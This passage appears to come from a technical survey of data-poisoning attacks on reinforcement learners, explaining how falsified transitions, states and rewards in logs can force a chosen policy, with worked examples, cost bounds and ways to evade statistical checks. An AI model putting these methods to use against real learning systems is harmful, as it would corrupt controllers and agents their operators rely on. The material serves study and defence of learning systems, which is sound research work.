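Large and varied states and actions make the sum larger, so each false record has less effect. Transition poisoning leaves the recorded states and actions true, but Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, concludes that an attacker who can also edit them should make them smaller, so that the learner appears to have explored less.

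No single θ fits all three records in the example, although the true data fit perfectly, and this mismatch could reveal the false record. If the attacker instead changed the next states to 1.03, 2.06 and 3.09, the records would fit θ = 1.03 exactly. Real data contain noise, so an attacker only has to keep the errors of fit looking normal. Russo did this on a simulated system with four state variables and 500 samples. The attack could change the recorded states and actions by at most 5% in overall size, and it had to keep several statistics of the errors within 5% of their original values. It shifted A by about 2, measured by the matrix norm, and B by about 0.15, and the statistical tests did not detect it.

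### Poisoning a linear-quadratic controller

A wrong estimate of A can cause bad control but does not always. Engineers often study this in linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic in the state and the control. The best policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K. The learner estimates A and B, then finds K by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation.

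Suppose the agent in the earlier example can act, so that s' = 0.9s + a, and its cost at each step is s² + a². The best policy is a = −0.54s. If the learner knows the effect of its actions but believes that θ is 1.03, it uses a = −0.64s. Its actions are larger than necessary, but the total cost rises by only 2%. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that, in problems of this kind, the extra cost grows with the square of the model error as long as that error is small enough. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore reduces the extra cost to about a hundredth.

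Larger errors can make the system unstable. If the attacker changes the last recorded next state to 9.2, the learner estimates θ at 2.29 and uses the policy a = −1.94s. The true state then changes sign at every step while its magnitude grows by about 4%, so the total cost is infinite. Mania and colleagues' guarantee does not cover errors this large. They note that for theory to guarantee stability, certainty equivalence needs a much more accurate model than a controller designed for uncertainty does.

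King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, tested whether an attacker could choose K by changing only the recorded states. Their learner is given the cost function and fits the dynamics by least squares. The attacker, who knows the learner's procedure, estimates the true dynamics from the clean data and searches for the nearest matrix A that would make the target K optimal. The attacker then simulates the system with this false A, using the recorded controls and the same starting state. The simulated states replace the recorded ones, and the controls and costs stay the same.

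The attack therefore combines transition and state poisoning, and the attacker has to replace every state after the first. King and colleagues wanted to change the data as little as possible, but their method minimizes the change in A, which does not guarantee the smallest change in the recorded states.

The attack was tested on two simulated systems. The first had four state variables, two controls and randomly chosen dynamics. The target policy K contained eight numbers, and the learner reproduced all of them to within 0.14. For example, one number was 4.69 without the attack and had a target of 9.36, and the poisoned learner arrived at 9.22. The system took much longer to settle under the poisoned policy.

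The second system was a car's active suspension, in which a controlled force acts between the body and the wheel. The spring's true stiffness was 16,000 newtons per metre, and the attacker wanted the learner to adopt the policy for a stiffness of 2,000.

| Number in K | Without the attack | Target | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body position | −0.31 | −1.74 | −1.70 |
| Body speed | −2.57 | −2.53 | −2.62 |
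| Wheel position | 30.52 | 32.10 | 30.80 |
| Wheel speed | 2.21 | 2.26 | 2.25 |

King and colleagues call this a success with a small amount of error. The first number moved almost all the way to its target, but the third moved less than a fifth of the way. The suspension took slightly longer to settle, which would make the ride less comfortable.

The false model of the suspension is also physically impossible. By definition, the wheel's position changes at a rate equal to its speed, but in the false A it changes 1.06 times as fast. A learner that fixed this entry of A at 1, instead of estimating it from data, would rule out this attack. The attacker would then have to look for a false model that is consistent with the laws of motion.

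### Later tasks

An estimated kernel contains no rewards, so a learner can reuse it when its task changes. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) gives the example of a robot, which may have many tasks with different rewards in the same physical world. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learner first collects transitions without rewards. It can then compute near-optimal policies for any number of reward functions.

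An agent that reuses the learned kernel for a new task also reuses its errors. After the 31 flips in the records of a, suppose the agent at Start gets a new task in which Bad gives a reward of 1 per step and Good gives 0. The true chance of reaching Bad is 0.2 for a and 0.5 for b, so a is worth 1.8 and b is worth 4.5. From the poisoned log, the learner estimates the chance for a at 0.51. It therefore values a at 4.59, chooses it, and again loses 2.7. The same false records had made the agent avoid a in the earlier task, where a was the better action. The attacker did not need to know about the second task to cause this loss.

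Some later tasks will be unaffected, because confusing Good and Bad does no harm when both give the same reward. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) study when a wrong model gives the same results as the true one in the Bellman equation. They prove that fewer wrong models do this as the set of policies and value functions grows, until only the true model remains. A false kernel can therefore be harmless for one task, but the more new tasks a learner uses it for, the more likely the error is to matter in one of them.

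It may then be too late to find the cause. The learner in *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (2021) keeps only the estimated model after exploration and discards the transition records. This saves storage, but nobody can later search the records for false transitions.

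## When altered transitions can force a chosen policy

The 31 flips at Start changed one decision. An attacker with a target policy wants to choose the agent's action in every state, and false transitions cannot always achieve that. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which they can, and bounds on how much the attacker has to change. The extended version covers more kinds of learner and attack.

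The attacker in this theory knows the true rewards and transition kernel, but changes only the kernel. In the offline case, the learner receives the altered environment and computes the best policy for it.

The learner in the 2020 paper maximizes its average reward per step instead of a discounted total. This suits tasks that never end, such as keeping a warehouse stocked. The average reward of a policy π is

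ρ(π) = Σ μ_π(s) R(s, π(s))

where μ_π(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s when it follows π. The theory assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows, so its starting point makes no difference in the long run.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker looks for the kernel P̂ that is closest to the true kernel P and satisfies

ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every other policy π

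π† is the target policy, ρ̂ is the average reward under P̂, and the margin ε is measured in reward per step. The size of the attack is the distance between the kernels, which for offline attacks is usually the largest total change in probability for any one state and action. Every next state must also keep at least a fraction δ of its original probability, so that all the states stay connected. δ can be tiny, and was 0.0001 in the experiments.

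In a small example of such an attack, an agent runs a machine that is either working or broken at the start of each hour. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each hour that starts with the machine working and 0 otherwise. It can run the machine fast or slowly. A working machine is still working an hour later with probability 0.5 if run fast and 0.8 if run slowly. A broken machine is working an hour later with probability 0.5 at either speed. The attacker wants the agent to choose "fast" in both states. Under that policy the machine works half the time, so the average reward is 0.5 per hour, compared with 0.71 if the agent runs the working machine slowly.

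### Checking one state at a time

With |A| actions in each of |S| states, the target policy has |A|^|S| − 1 alternatives. For two actions and 100 states, that is more than 10^30, far too many to check. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only needs to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are |S|(|A| − 1) of these, or 100 in this example.

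If the target policy's average reward is at least ε higher than that of every neighbour, meaning every policy that differs from it in exactly one state, then it is at least ε higher than that of every other policy. The proof changes a rival policy into a neighbour one state at a time. No change of action in a single state improves the target, which in a Markov decision process is enough to make it the best policy overall. So if a rival differs from the target in several states, there is at least one where it can switch to the target's action without lowering its average reward. Repeating this until only one difference remains produces a neighbour that earns at least as much as the rival. Since that neighbour earns at least ε less than the target, the rival does too.

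### Why the general problem is difficult

The lemma reduces the number of conditions, but each one is still awkward. The time shares μ depend on the kernel through

μ_π(s) = Σ P̂(s|s', π(s')) μ_π(s')

where the sum runs over all states s'. The attacker is choosing P̂, so both factors in each term are unknown. If the attacker raises the chance that a machine run fast keeps working, for instance, an agent that follows the target policy spends more time with a working machine. The average reward of the target changes, and so does that of the neighbour that uses the slow setting only on a broken machine.

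Products of unknowns generally make an optimization problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and a search that keeps improving its solution ends at the best one. In a non-convex problem, such a search can get stuck at a poor solution or fail to find an acceptable one even when one exists.

Rakhsha and colleagues therefore solve the general problem only approximately. They generate a pool of transition kernels in which the target policy's actions lead to better outcomes, solve an easier problem starting from each, and keep the result that changes the original transitions least. Ghatrani faced the same difficulty in operations research when looking for transition probabilities that make a given policy optimal. On randomly generated problems, a heuristic that solves a sequence of linear problems ran faster and found better solutions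 than an exact method.

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had formally analysed how hard it is to decide whether a transition-only attack exists. They studied a related case, in which the attacker controls a second agent in the same environment and can influence the learner only through that agent's behaviour. They showed that deciding whether such an attacker can force the target policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every case unless P = NP.

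### Leaving the target policy's transitions alone

The problem becomes convex if the attacker leaves the outcomes of the target policy's own actions unchanged and alters only those of other actions. Under this restriction, the attacker can calculate the target's average reward and state values once, from the true environment. (With average rewards, V(s) measures how much more the agent collects in total from s onwards than it would at its average rate.)

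The first step uses a known identity. If a neighbour takes action a in state s instead of the target's action, the target's advantage over it is

ρ(π†) − ρ(neighbour) = μ(s) × (V(s) − Q(s, a))

where μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s. The value Q(s, a) depends on the altered probabilities only through a weighted sum of known state values, so it is linear in them.

That leaves μ(s), which equals 1 divided by the average time between visits to s. After taking action a, the neighbour follows the target policy until it is back in s. Write T(s', s) for the expected number of steps this takes from s', which the attacker can also calculate in advance. The average time between visits is then 1 + Σ P̂(s'|s, a) T(s', s), with T(s, s) = 0, and the condition for success becomes

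V(s) − Q(s, a) ≥ ε (1 + Σ P̂(s'|s, a) T(s', s))

Both sides are now linear in the unknown probabilities. Each condition also involves only one state and action, so the attacker can solve |S|(|A| − 1) small problems separately.

In the machine example, a working machine is worth 1 more than a broken one under the target policy, and a repair takes two hours on average. Let p be the altered chance that a machine run slowly keeps working. With ε = 0.1, the condition is 0.5 − p ≥ 0.1 × (1 + 2(1 − p)), so p can be at most 0.25. The attacker must lower it from 0.8, which changes the probabilities of the two next states by a total of 1.1. By a similar calculation, the slow setting can restore a broken machine with probability at most 1/3, down from 0.5.

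Leaving the target's transitions unchanged can require much larger changes elsewhere. Suppose the attacker may also change the fast setting and gives it a 0.73 chance of leaving the machine working, whether it was working or broken before. The attacker then only needs to lower p to 0.57 and the slow setting's chance of restoring a broken machine to 0.45. No state and action changes by more than 0.46, which is less than half the earlier maximum.

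### Sending unwanted actions to the worst state

To make an action unattractive, the attacker redirects it towards the state with the lowest value under the target policy, which Rakhsha and colleagues call the sink. Whether this works depends on how bad the sink is. Their test uses the quantity

β(s, a) = R(s, π†(s)) − R(s, a) + B(s) − V_min − δ (V_max − V_min)

B(s) is the expected value of the next state when the agent takes the target's action, and V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest state values. The first two terms compare the immediate rewards of the target's action and the unwanted action. The next two compare B(s) with the value of the sink. The last term allows for the small fraction δ of probability that the attacker can't redirect. β is therefore the smallest lead the target's action can have over the unwanted action once the attacker has redirected the unwanted action as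 far as possible.

Their Theorem 2 guarantees that the attack is possible if every unwanted action either already loses by the required margin or satisfies

β(s, a) ≥ ε (1 + D)

where D is the longest expected time the target policy needs to get from any state to any other. For the machine, D = 2 and β is about 0.5, so the theorem guarantees success for margins up to about 0.167. If the attacker leaves the fast setting unchanged, this is also the largest margin possible, because even certain breakdowns after slow running would give no more.

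Full redirection is often more than the attacker needs. Let χ(s, a) be the amount by which the unwanted action's value exceeds the target action's in the true environment, or zero if it doesn't. Redirecting a share λ of the action's transitions moves its lead steadily from χ to at most −β. It therefore reaches the required deficit of ε(1 + D) by the time

λ = (χ(s, a) + ε (1 + D)) / (χ(s, a) + β(s, a))

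The transition probabilities for that state and action change by at most 2λ in total, because the redirected probability is subtracted from some states and added to another. For running the working machine slowly, χ = 0.3 and λ = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The chance of staying in working order falls to 0.2, slightly below the 0.25 that would have been enough, because the formula uses the longest possible return time.

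Theorem 2 also gives a minimum cost for any successful attack, including attacks on the target's own transitions:

cost × max |V| ≥ (δα/2) × max χ

Here α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs, which is 0.7 for the machine. The factor δ makes this bound very weak. At δ = 0.0001, the lower bound for the machine is about 0.00002, while the upper bound is 1.5. The theorem is more useful for showing that an attack is possible than for showing that its cost must be high.

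An attack can fail when the rewards are too similar. A policy's average reward lies between the lowest and highest rewards, so if all the rewards are within ε of each other, no kernel gives the target policy a margin larger than ε. It also fails when the unwanted action's reward is so high that even the worst next state doesn't cancel the gain. Suppose running the working machine slowly earned 1.6 an hour instead of 1. If the machine then broke down every time, the agent would earn 1.6 in one hour and nothing for the next two on average, or 0.53 an hour, which is still more than the 0.5 from running it fast.

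The condition in Theorem 2 is sufficient but not necessary, as this version of the machine shows. The theorem offers no guarantee here, but an attacker who also makes fast running keep the machine working 99% of the time raises the target's average reward to 0.98, well above 0.53. Rakhsha and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient test for attackers who leave the target's transitions alone. Under this test, the attacker should send the agent to the state s' that minimizes V(s') + ε T(s', s), which isn't always the state with the lowest value. The second term favours states from which the agent soon returns to s, because the margin is an average over time and a mistake the agent can rarely repeat reduces its reward per step only slightly.

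### Attacks on an agent that is still learning

An online learner may never settle on one policy, so Rakhsha and colleagues measure an attack's success by the average mismatch, the fraction of steps up to time T at which the agent's action differs from the target policy's. They also define an average cost, which in its simplest form is the average change per step that the attacker makes to the next-state probabilities.

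The attacker first computes an altered kernel in which the target policy is best by ε, and then uses it to generate every next state. The argument depends on the learner's regret, the total reward it loses compared with following the best policy throughout. In the altered environment the target policy is the best one, so each deviation from it adds to the regret. If μ_max is the largest share of time any neighbour spends in the state where it deviates, each deviation costs at least ε/μ_max on average. The expected average mismatch is therefore at most

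μ_max / (εT) × (expected regret + 2 max |V|)

where the last term allows for the values of the first and last states. Good online algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than T, so their average mismatch tends to zero. The better such a learner is at finding the best policy, the faster it adopts the attacker's.

The attacker's interventions decline in the same way if the altered kernel leaves the target policy's transitions unchanged, because the attacker then has to intervene only when the agent deviates from that policy, which happens less and less often. An attack that also changes the target policy's transitions may require less alteration overall against an offline learner. Against an online learner, however, the attacker has to keep intervening even after the agent has adopted the target policy, because the agent continues to visit the altered transitions.

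These guarantees can be loose. UCRL, a standard online algorithm, has regret that grows roughly with the square root of T, so the bound on the mismatch halves when T quadruples. For the machine with ε = 0.1, however, the published regret bound for UCRL guarantees a mismatch below 100% only after about 30 million steps. A very small δ can loosen the guarantee further because it allows an altered environment in which the agent takes a long time to get from some states to others, and the regret bound grows with that time.

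### Experiments

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on a chain of four states, with two actions, left and right. The chosen move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands in one of the four states at random. The two middle states give a reward of 0.5, one end gives −0.5, and the reward at the other end varied between experiments from −5 to 5. The target policy was to go right in every state.

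Against an offline learner, the approximate method for the general problem found no feasible transition attacks once the margin exceeded 0.85, though this doesn't prove that none existed. Reward attacks succeeded at every margin because an attacker can lower a reward without limit, but larger margins required larger changes to the rewards.

Leaving the target's transitions unchanged raised the attacker's cost considerably but took much less computing time. The table gives run times for the original chain and a longer one. The figures for joint attacks on rewards and transitions come from the extended version.

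| Attack | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions, any action | 3.30 s | 157 s |
| Transitions, target's actions spared | 0.03 s | 1.17 s |
| Rewards and transitions, any action | 8.35 s | 273 s |
| Rewards and transitions, target's actions spared | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

In the online test, the learner used UCRL, the margin was 0.1, and the attacker did not use any knowledge of the algorithm. Over 20 runs, the attack that left the target policy's transitions unchanged led the agent to follow that policy, while the attack's average cost kept falling. The total cost of the unrestricted attack grew in proportion to time, as the theory predicts. Results followed the same pattern in a second environment, a navigation-based task with nine states.

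### Discounted rewards and joint attacks

In the extended version, Rakhsha and colleagues show that the single-state check and the convex reformulation also work for learners that discount future rewards. For such online learners, they replace regret with a count of the steps where the agent takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. In the altered environment, the target is the only policy within ε of the best, so this count equals the number of mismatches.

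Q-learning never stopped exploring in the experiments. It took a random action in one step out of 1,000, so it kept deviating from the target policy. Its average mismatch and the attacker's average cost therefore fell at first and then levelled off. With UCRL, both averages continued to fall. At γ = 0.99, the attack on transitions alone failed on the four-state chain for margins above 0.75.

The extended version also lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together, with a price C_r per unit of reward and C_p per unit of probability change. Moving an amount m of probability from state s' to the sink costs 2mC_p and lowers the action's value by γm(V(s') − V_min). Cutting the reward to get the same reduction costs C_r times that reduction. Changing transitions is therefore cheaper only if

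γ C_r (V(s') − V_min) > 2 C_p

The experiments used C_r = 3, C_p = 1 and γ = 0.99, so redirecting a transition to the sink reduced the attack cost only if the original next state was worth at least 0.67 more than the sink. Rakhsha and colleagues use this rule to construct an attack that redirects the most valuable next states first, then cuts rewards to make up any remaining difference. Joint attacks, which change both rewards and transitions, were always feasible and could have a much lower attack cost than changing only one.

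### From altered environments to edited records

The offline results also apply to edited logs, where the attacker doesn't need the true kernel. The attack starts from the kernel the learner would have estimated from the clean log, which an attacker who can read the log can compute by counting transitions. Li and colleagues designed their attack for an attacker who has to alter records as they arrive and so has no finished log to count.

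Suppose the machine's log has 100 records for each setting in each state, with next states in proportion to their true probabilities. To get a margin of 0.1 without altering records of the fast setting, the attacker changes the next state from "working" to "broken" in 72 of the 400 records. Of these, 55 are records of the slow setting on the working machine and 17 are records of the slow setting on the broken machine. A margin of 0.01 would require changing only 35 records.

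However, the distance between kernels doesn't reliably indicate the number of edits. The attack that also changed the fast setting had less than half the distance, but it requires 74 edits because it makes smaller changes to more actions. The distance also doesn't depend on how many records each action has, so an attacker who wants to edit as few records as possible should weight each change by that number. If the attacker cannot change the target's transitions, the problem stays convex, apart from the rounding to whole records.

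Redirection may also produce records of impossible transitions. The theory limits how far the attacker can lower a probability but allows any state to be the sink, even one that the action could never lead to. If false next states must come from the reachable set, the worst state may be unavailable, and the attacker will be unable to force some target policies. The chain experiments don't show this effect because the random moves make every state reachable from every other.

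The online guarantees are harder to transfer to attacks that only edit the stored record, because their proof assumes that the agent really moves to the next state that the altered kernel produces. Under such an attack, the agent moves according to the true kernel but learns from the false one, so the regret bound no longer applies. Tabular Q-learning should still learn the target policy if it keeps trying every action in every state, since its updates depend on the recorded next states and not on how the agent reached the current one. The theorems don't establish how long this would take.

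The size of the environment also limits the attack. Rakhsha and colleagues use tables of states and actions for all their calculations, and they leave continuous and large environments to future work. Even in the fast version of the attack, the attacker must solve for a set of probabilities for each unwanted action in each state, so an attacker could not write the problem down for a robot that learns from camera images.

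## How the attack differs from changing rewards only

An attacker who can edit a log could change the rewards and leave the next states alone. The learner would then learn correctly where its actions lead but be wrong about the rewards they bring. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that earlier research on poisoning reinforcement learners dealt only with false rewards. Ma and colleagues worked out this attack for a certainty-equivalent learner. Their attacker can read the whole log, knows how the learner makes its estimates, and can change any reward by any amount.

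### Working backwards from a policy to the rewards

The attack uses a rearranged form of the Bellman equation. If the learned kernel P̂ stays fixed, then

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P̂(s'|s, a) max Q(s', a')

where the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. The attacker can write down any table of action values and read off the rewards that produce it. The correspondence is one to one, so each Q table comes from exactly one table of rewards.

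To force a target policy, the attacker could set Q to ε for the target action in every state and to 0 for every other action. The equation then gives a reward of (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest. This works for any target policy, provided the log contains every action in every state at least once.

These rewards may look nothing like the original ones, so Ma and colleagues search for the smallest change that works. The unknowns are the false rewards in the log, the learner's reward estimates R̂ and its action values Q. They must satisfy three conditions:

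- R̂(s, a) is the average of the rewards recorded for (s, a).
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s'|s, a) Q(s', π†(s')), where π† is the target policy.
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a.

The attacker can compute P̂ from the log in advance, so all three conditions are linear in the unknowns. The problem is therefore convex, and standard software can find the smallest change that achieves the attack.

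In the example with states A and B, staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The learner values staying at 10 and moving at 9. Suppose the attacker wants it to move in both states and to value moving at least 1 higher than staying. The smallest attack that achieves this swaps the rewards, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1. The learner now values moving at 10 and staying at 9. Ma and colleagues measure the size of an attack as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the rewards. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the size is 2.

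A change of the same size can also leave the policy unchanged. Ma and colleagues compare their attack with reward shaping, which developers use to speed up learning. Shaping adds the discounted value of the next state to each reward and subtracts the value of the current state. In this example, it lowers all four rewards by 1, which is also a change of size 2, but staying is still worth 1 more than moving.

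Ma and colleagues also prove bounds on the cost. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's original value falls short of the best alternative plus ε. Then

½ (1 − γ) Δ m^(1/α) ≤ cost ≤ ½ (1 + γ) Δ N^(1/α)

where N is the number of records in the log and m is the smallest number for any one state and action. The exponent depends on how the attacker measures cost: α = 1 means the sum of the absolute changes, and α = 2 the square root of the sum of squares. In the example, Δ = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. They are far apart, but an attacker can calculate them from the clean log before designing an attack.

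The factor ½(1 + γ) comes from splitting the gap Δ evenly. The attacker can close it by raising the target actions' values by Δ/2 and lowering the other actions' values by Δ/2. An unwanted action's reward must then fall by Δ/2, and by up to γΔ/2 more to offset the higher value of the state it leads to.

The changes to the rewards can be small compared with the original rewards. In one grid world, the agent could leave by a nearby exit worth 1 or a more distant exit worth 2, and each step subtracted 1. The changes needed to send it to the distant exit measured 0.38, while the original rewards measured 11.09 on the same scale. In another test, the learner estimated the dynamics and the quadratic cost of a simulated vehicle from 400 records. The attack made the vehicle stop near the point (0, 1) instead of the origin, with changes measuring 0.73 compared with 112.94 for the original rewards.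 The typical change was about 0.04 per record, while the typical reward had a size of 5.6. The guarantee that an attack can produce any policy does not extend to this learner, which can only learn policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost, so Ma and colleagues chose a target of that kind.

### Why false next states cannot make the agent move

An attacker who can only falsify next states cannot make "always move" the best policy in this example, even by recording transitions that are impossible in the real environment. Moving earns a reward of 0 in both states, so an agent that always moves earns nothing, wherever the moves appear to lead. One "stay" earns 1 immediately, and the rewards that follow cannot total less than 0, so always moving is worse.

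In fact, false next states can't change this learner's policy at all, because staying pays the highest available reward in both states.

With the true rewards fixed, the Bellman equation requires Q(s, a) − R(s, a) to equal γ times a weighted average of the state values. This difference must therefore lie between γ V_min and γ V_max, the discounted values of the worst and best states. An attacker who chooses rewards can produce any Q table, but one who chooses next states can produce only tables that satisfy this condition for every state and action. When there are three or more states, many different transition kernels can also produce the same Q table, because they can give the same weighted averages.

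### Why the cheapest attack is harder to find

For a fixed policy, action values are linear in the rewards, so if two sets of false rewards each make the target policy best by a margin of ε, their average does too. The average of two false transition kernels may not, because action values depend on products of transition probabilities over successive steps.

Suppose an unwanted action leads to a prize in two steps, and each step always succeeds. The prize is worth 10 after discounting, and the target action is worth 1. The attacker can make the learner prefer the target action by falsifying the records of either step so that it always appears to fail. But the average of these two attacks makes each step appear to fail half the time, which leaves an apparent 25% chance of the prize. The learner then values the unwanted action at 2.5 and still prefers it.

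Rakhsha and colleagues showed that a successful reward attack always exists for learners that maximize average reward, and that finding the one that changes rewards the least is also a convex problem. On their chain of 100 states, computing this attack took 0.83 seconds, while finding an approximate solution to the transition problem took 157 seconds.

If the attacker leaves the target actions' rewards alone, there is even a formula. The attacker lowers the reward of each unwanted action by

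(ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε) / μ(s)

or leaves it unchanged if this is negative. As before, ρ is the average reward per step, and μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s, the one state where it departs from the target. For the machine that the attacker wants the agent to run fast, with a margin of 0.1, the false reward for running it slowly when it works is 0.56 instead of 1. The false reward for running it slowly when broken is −0.2 instead of 0. If slow running truly earned 1.6, the attacker would simply lower that to 0.56 as well. False next states could not force the target policy in that case unless the attacker also changed the outcomes of running fast.

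### How much one edit can change

If the learner has n records of an action in a state, adding x to the reward in one of them raises the action's estimated reward by x/n. The attacker can make x as large as needed. In the two-state example, one false reward is enough. If the record of moving from A shows a reward of 4.3 instead of 0, the learner will move in both states, because moving back from B lets it collect the large reward again.

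A false next state changes the action's estimated value by at most γ(V_max − V_min)/n, before any effects of returning to the same state. At Start, each flip raised the value of b by 0.09, so the attacker needed 31 flips to raise it from 4.5 to above a's 7.2. An attacker who could write any reward would need to change only one of the 100 records of b. Replacing a reward of 0 with 271 would raise b's estimated value by 2.71, just enough to overtake a. However, that reward would be easy to notice in a log where all the others are 0 or 1.

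If the learner rejects rewards outside the range from 0 to 1, the attacker loses this advantage. Changing all 100 rewards for b at Start from 0 to 1 raises b's value only to 5.5, and the rewards for a are already 0. So no permitted change to Start's rewards can make b worth as much as a. The attacker can still succeed by exchanging the rewards of Good and Bad, which makes a worth 1.8 and b worth 4.5.

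Changing only rewards takes more edits than falsifying next states. Suppose the log has 100 records of Good and 100 of Bad. The learner switches to b once Bad's average recorded reward exceeds Good's, which takes 101 false rewards. Each false reward closes 0.027 of the gap, less than a third of what one flipped next state closes.

More generally, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a false reward changes the value of its action by at most 1/n, not counting return visits. A false next state can change it by up to γ/((1 − γ)n), because the value of a state includes all the rewards expected from then on. This limit is 9/n at γ = 0.9 and 99/n at γ = 0.99. It is higher than the limit for a false reward whenever γ exceeds 0.5, but reaching it requires states with the highest and lowest possible values.

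Limiting the range of rewards does not by itself protect an offline learner. An attacker who can edit every record can set the rewards of all target actions to 1 and all others to 0. The target policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, and each deviation loses a reward of 1. Ma and colleagues' attack on the two-state example does this. The attacker fails only if another limit applies, such as a cap on the fraction of records poisoned or on the size of each change.

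Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who can change each reward given to an online Q-learner by at most c. They proved that the learner's Q table eventually stays within c/(1 − γ) of the true one, whatever the attacker does. If the best action's true Q value exceeds that of every alternative by at least g in every state, the learner therefore finds the best policy as long as c is below (1 − γ)g/2. They also proved that the attacker can force the learner to adopt the target policy if c is above (1 + γ)G/2, where G is the largest gap in true Q value between the best action and the target action in any state.

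In the two-state example, g and G are both 1, so the attack fails when c is below 0.05 and succeeds when c is above 0.95. The theorems don't cover values in between. An attacker who makes the same change every time needs c to be greater than 0.5, because raising the reward for moving by 0.5 and lowering the reward for staying by 0.5 only makes the two rewards equal.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ greatly in value. This helps against an attacker with a fixed cap on reward changes, but scaling up the rewards doesn't help against false next states. If the reward for Good were 100 per step instead of 1, the gap at Start would grow from 2.7 to 270, but each flip would narrow it by 9 instead of 0.09, so the attacker would still need 31 flips.

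### What the learner still gets right

A reward-only attack leaves the learned kernel as accurate as before. If the attacker exchanges the rewards of Good and Bad, the learner still estimates that a leads to Good 80% of the time and b 50%. Given a new task with true rewards, it will plan correctly from the same transition counts. The 31 flips, in contrast, could make it plan badly in later tasks too.

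Developers often write the reward function themselves. A learner that knows this function can recalculate the recorded rewards, which defeats an attack that changes only rewards. King, Do and Chen gave their controller the true cost function, so false costs would have had no effect on it, but their attack, which changed the recorded states, still worked.

Developers who know the reward function can sometimes detect a false next state as well. In the self-driving car's log, the altered records show a crash with a reward of 0. If the developers had set a penalty of 100 for crashing, the reward would contradict the next state, and the attacker would have to falsify both to hide the change. Comparing the two works only if the reward depends on the next state, not just on the current state and action.

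### When reward-only attacks fail

Online attackers usually leave the target actions' rewards unchanged, as they do the transitions, because otherwise they would have to keep intervening indefinitely. Rangi and colleagues proved that a reward attack with this restriction cannot force every target policy if rewards must also stay between 0 and 1.

The counterexample has two states, C and D, and episodes of two steps. The agent can stay or move. Moving gives a reward of 1 in both states, staying in C gives 0.25, and staying in D gives 0.6. The attacker wants the agent always to stay. An agent that starts in C and stays twice gets a total of 0.5. Even if the attacker cuts the reward for moving to 0, an agent that moves to D and then stays gets 0.6, so always staying can't be the best policy.

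The attacker could solve this by raising the reward for staying in C from 0.25 to just over 0.3. This is a single small change in an offline log, but online the attacker would have to repeat it every time the agent stayed in C, so the total change would grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

False next states alone would not work here either, because the last step of an episode has no later rewards for them to affect, and moving gives a reward of 1 while staying gives at most 0.6. Falsifying both rewards and next states does work. If every record of moving from C shows a reward of 0 and a return to C, then moving once and staying once appears to earn 0.25, less than the 0.5 from staying twice. The attacker completes the attack by also recording a reward of 0 for moving from D.

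Rangi and colleagues use a similar combination online. Whenever the agent chooses an unwanted action, their attacker secretly carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The attacker thus controls both the next state and the reward, without needing to know anything about the environment. If the learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the total amount of tampering grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that replacing actions without changing rewards is not always enough.

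In the machine example, false next states succeed where false rewards fail. Suppose again that rewards must stay between 0 and 1 and that the attacker doesn't change the rewards for running fast. At either speed, a broken machine gives a reward of 0 and has the same chance of working again an hour later. The attacker can't lower the reward for running it slowly below 0, so changing rewards alone can't make "fast" strictly better than "slow" on a broken machine. By changing 72 next states, the attacker could make "fast" better by a margin of 0.1.

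With unbounded rewards, an online attacker can always add a large enough penalty to an unwanted action. In Rangi and colleagues' attack, the false reward for that action is so low that no later rewards can make up for it. Suppose nine steps remain after the current one, average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target action gives a reward of 0.5 and the margin is 0.1. The false reward is then 0.5 − 0.1 − 9 = −8.6. The attacker needs only estimates of the rewards and can ignore the transition probabilities, because the penalty is large enough for the worst case. By contrast, an attacker who falsifies next states must at least know which states the learner values highly.

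*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for whether an online reward attack can succeed with little tampering. The test applies to linear MDPs, where a list of numbers called features describes each state-action pair, and the expected rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features. An ordinary table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

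The test finds the false reward weights that give the target policy the largest margin, ε*, in the states it visits. The weights must stay within a fixed size and leave the rewards of the target policy's actions unchanged. As in Ma and colleagues' attack, the kernel is fixed, so the problem is convex. If ε* is positive, an attacker can make any learner whose regret grows slowly follow the target policy in nearly all episodes, while the total falsification grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In Rangi and colleagues' counterexample, ε* is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

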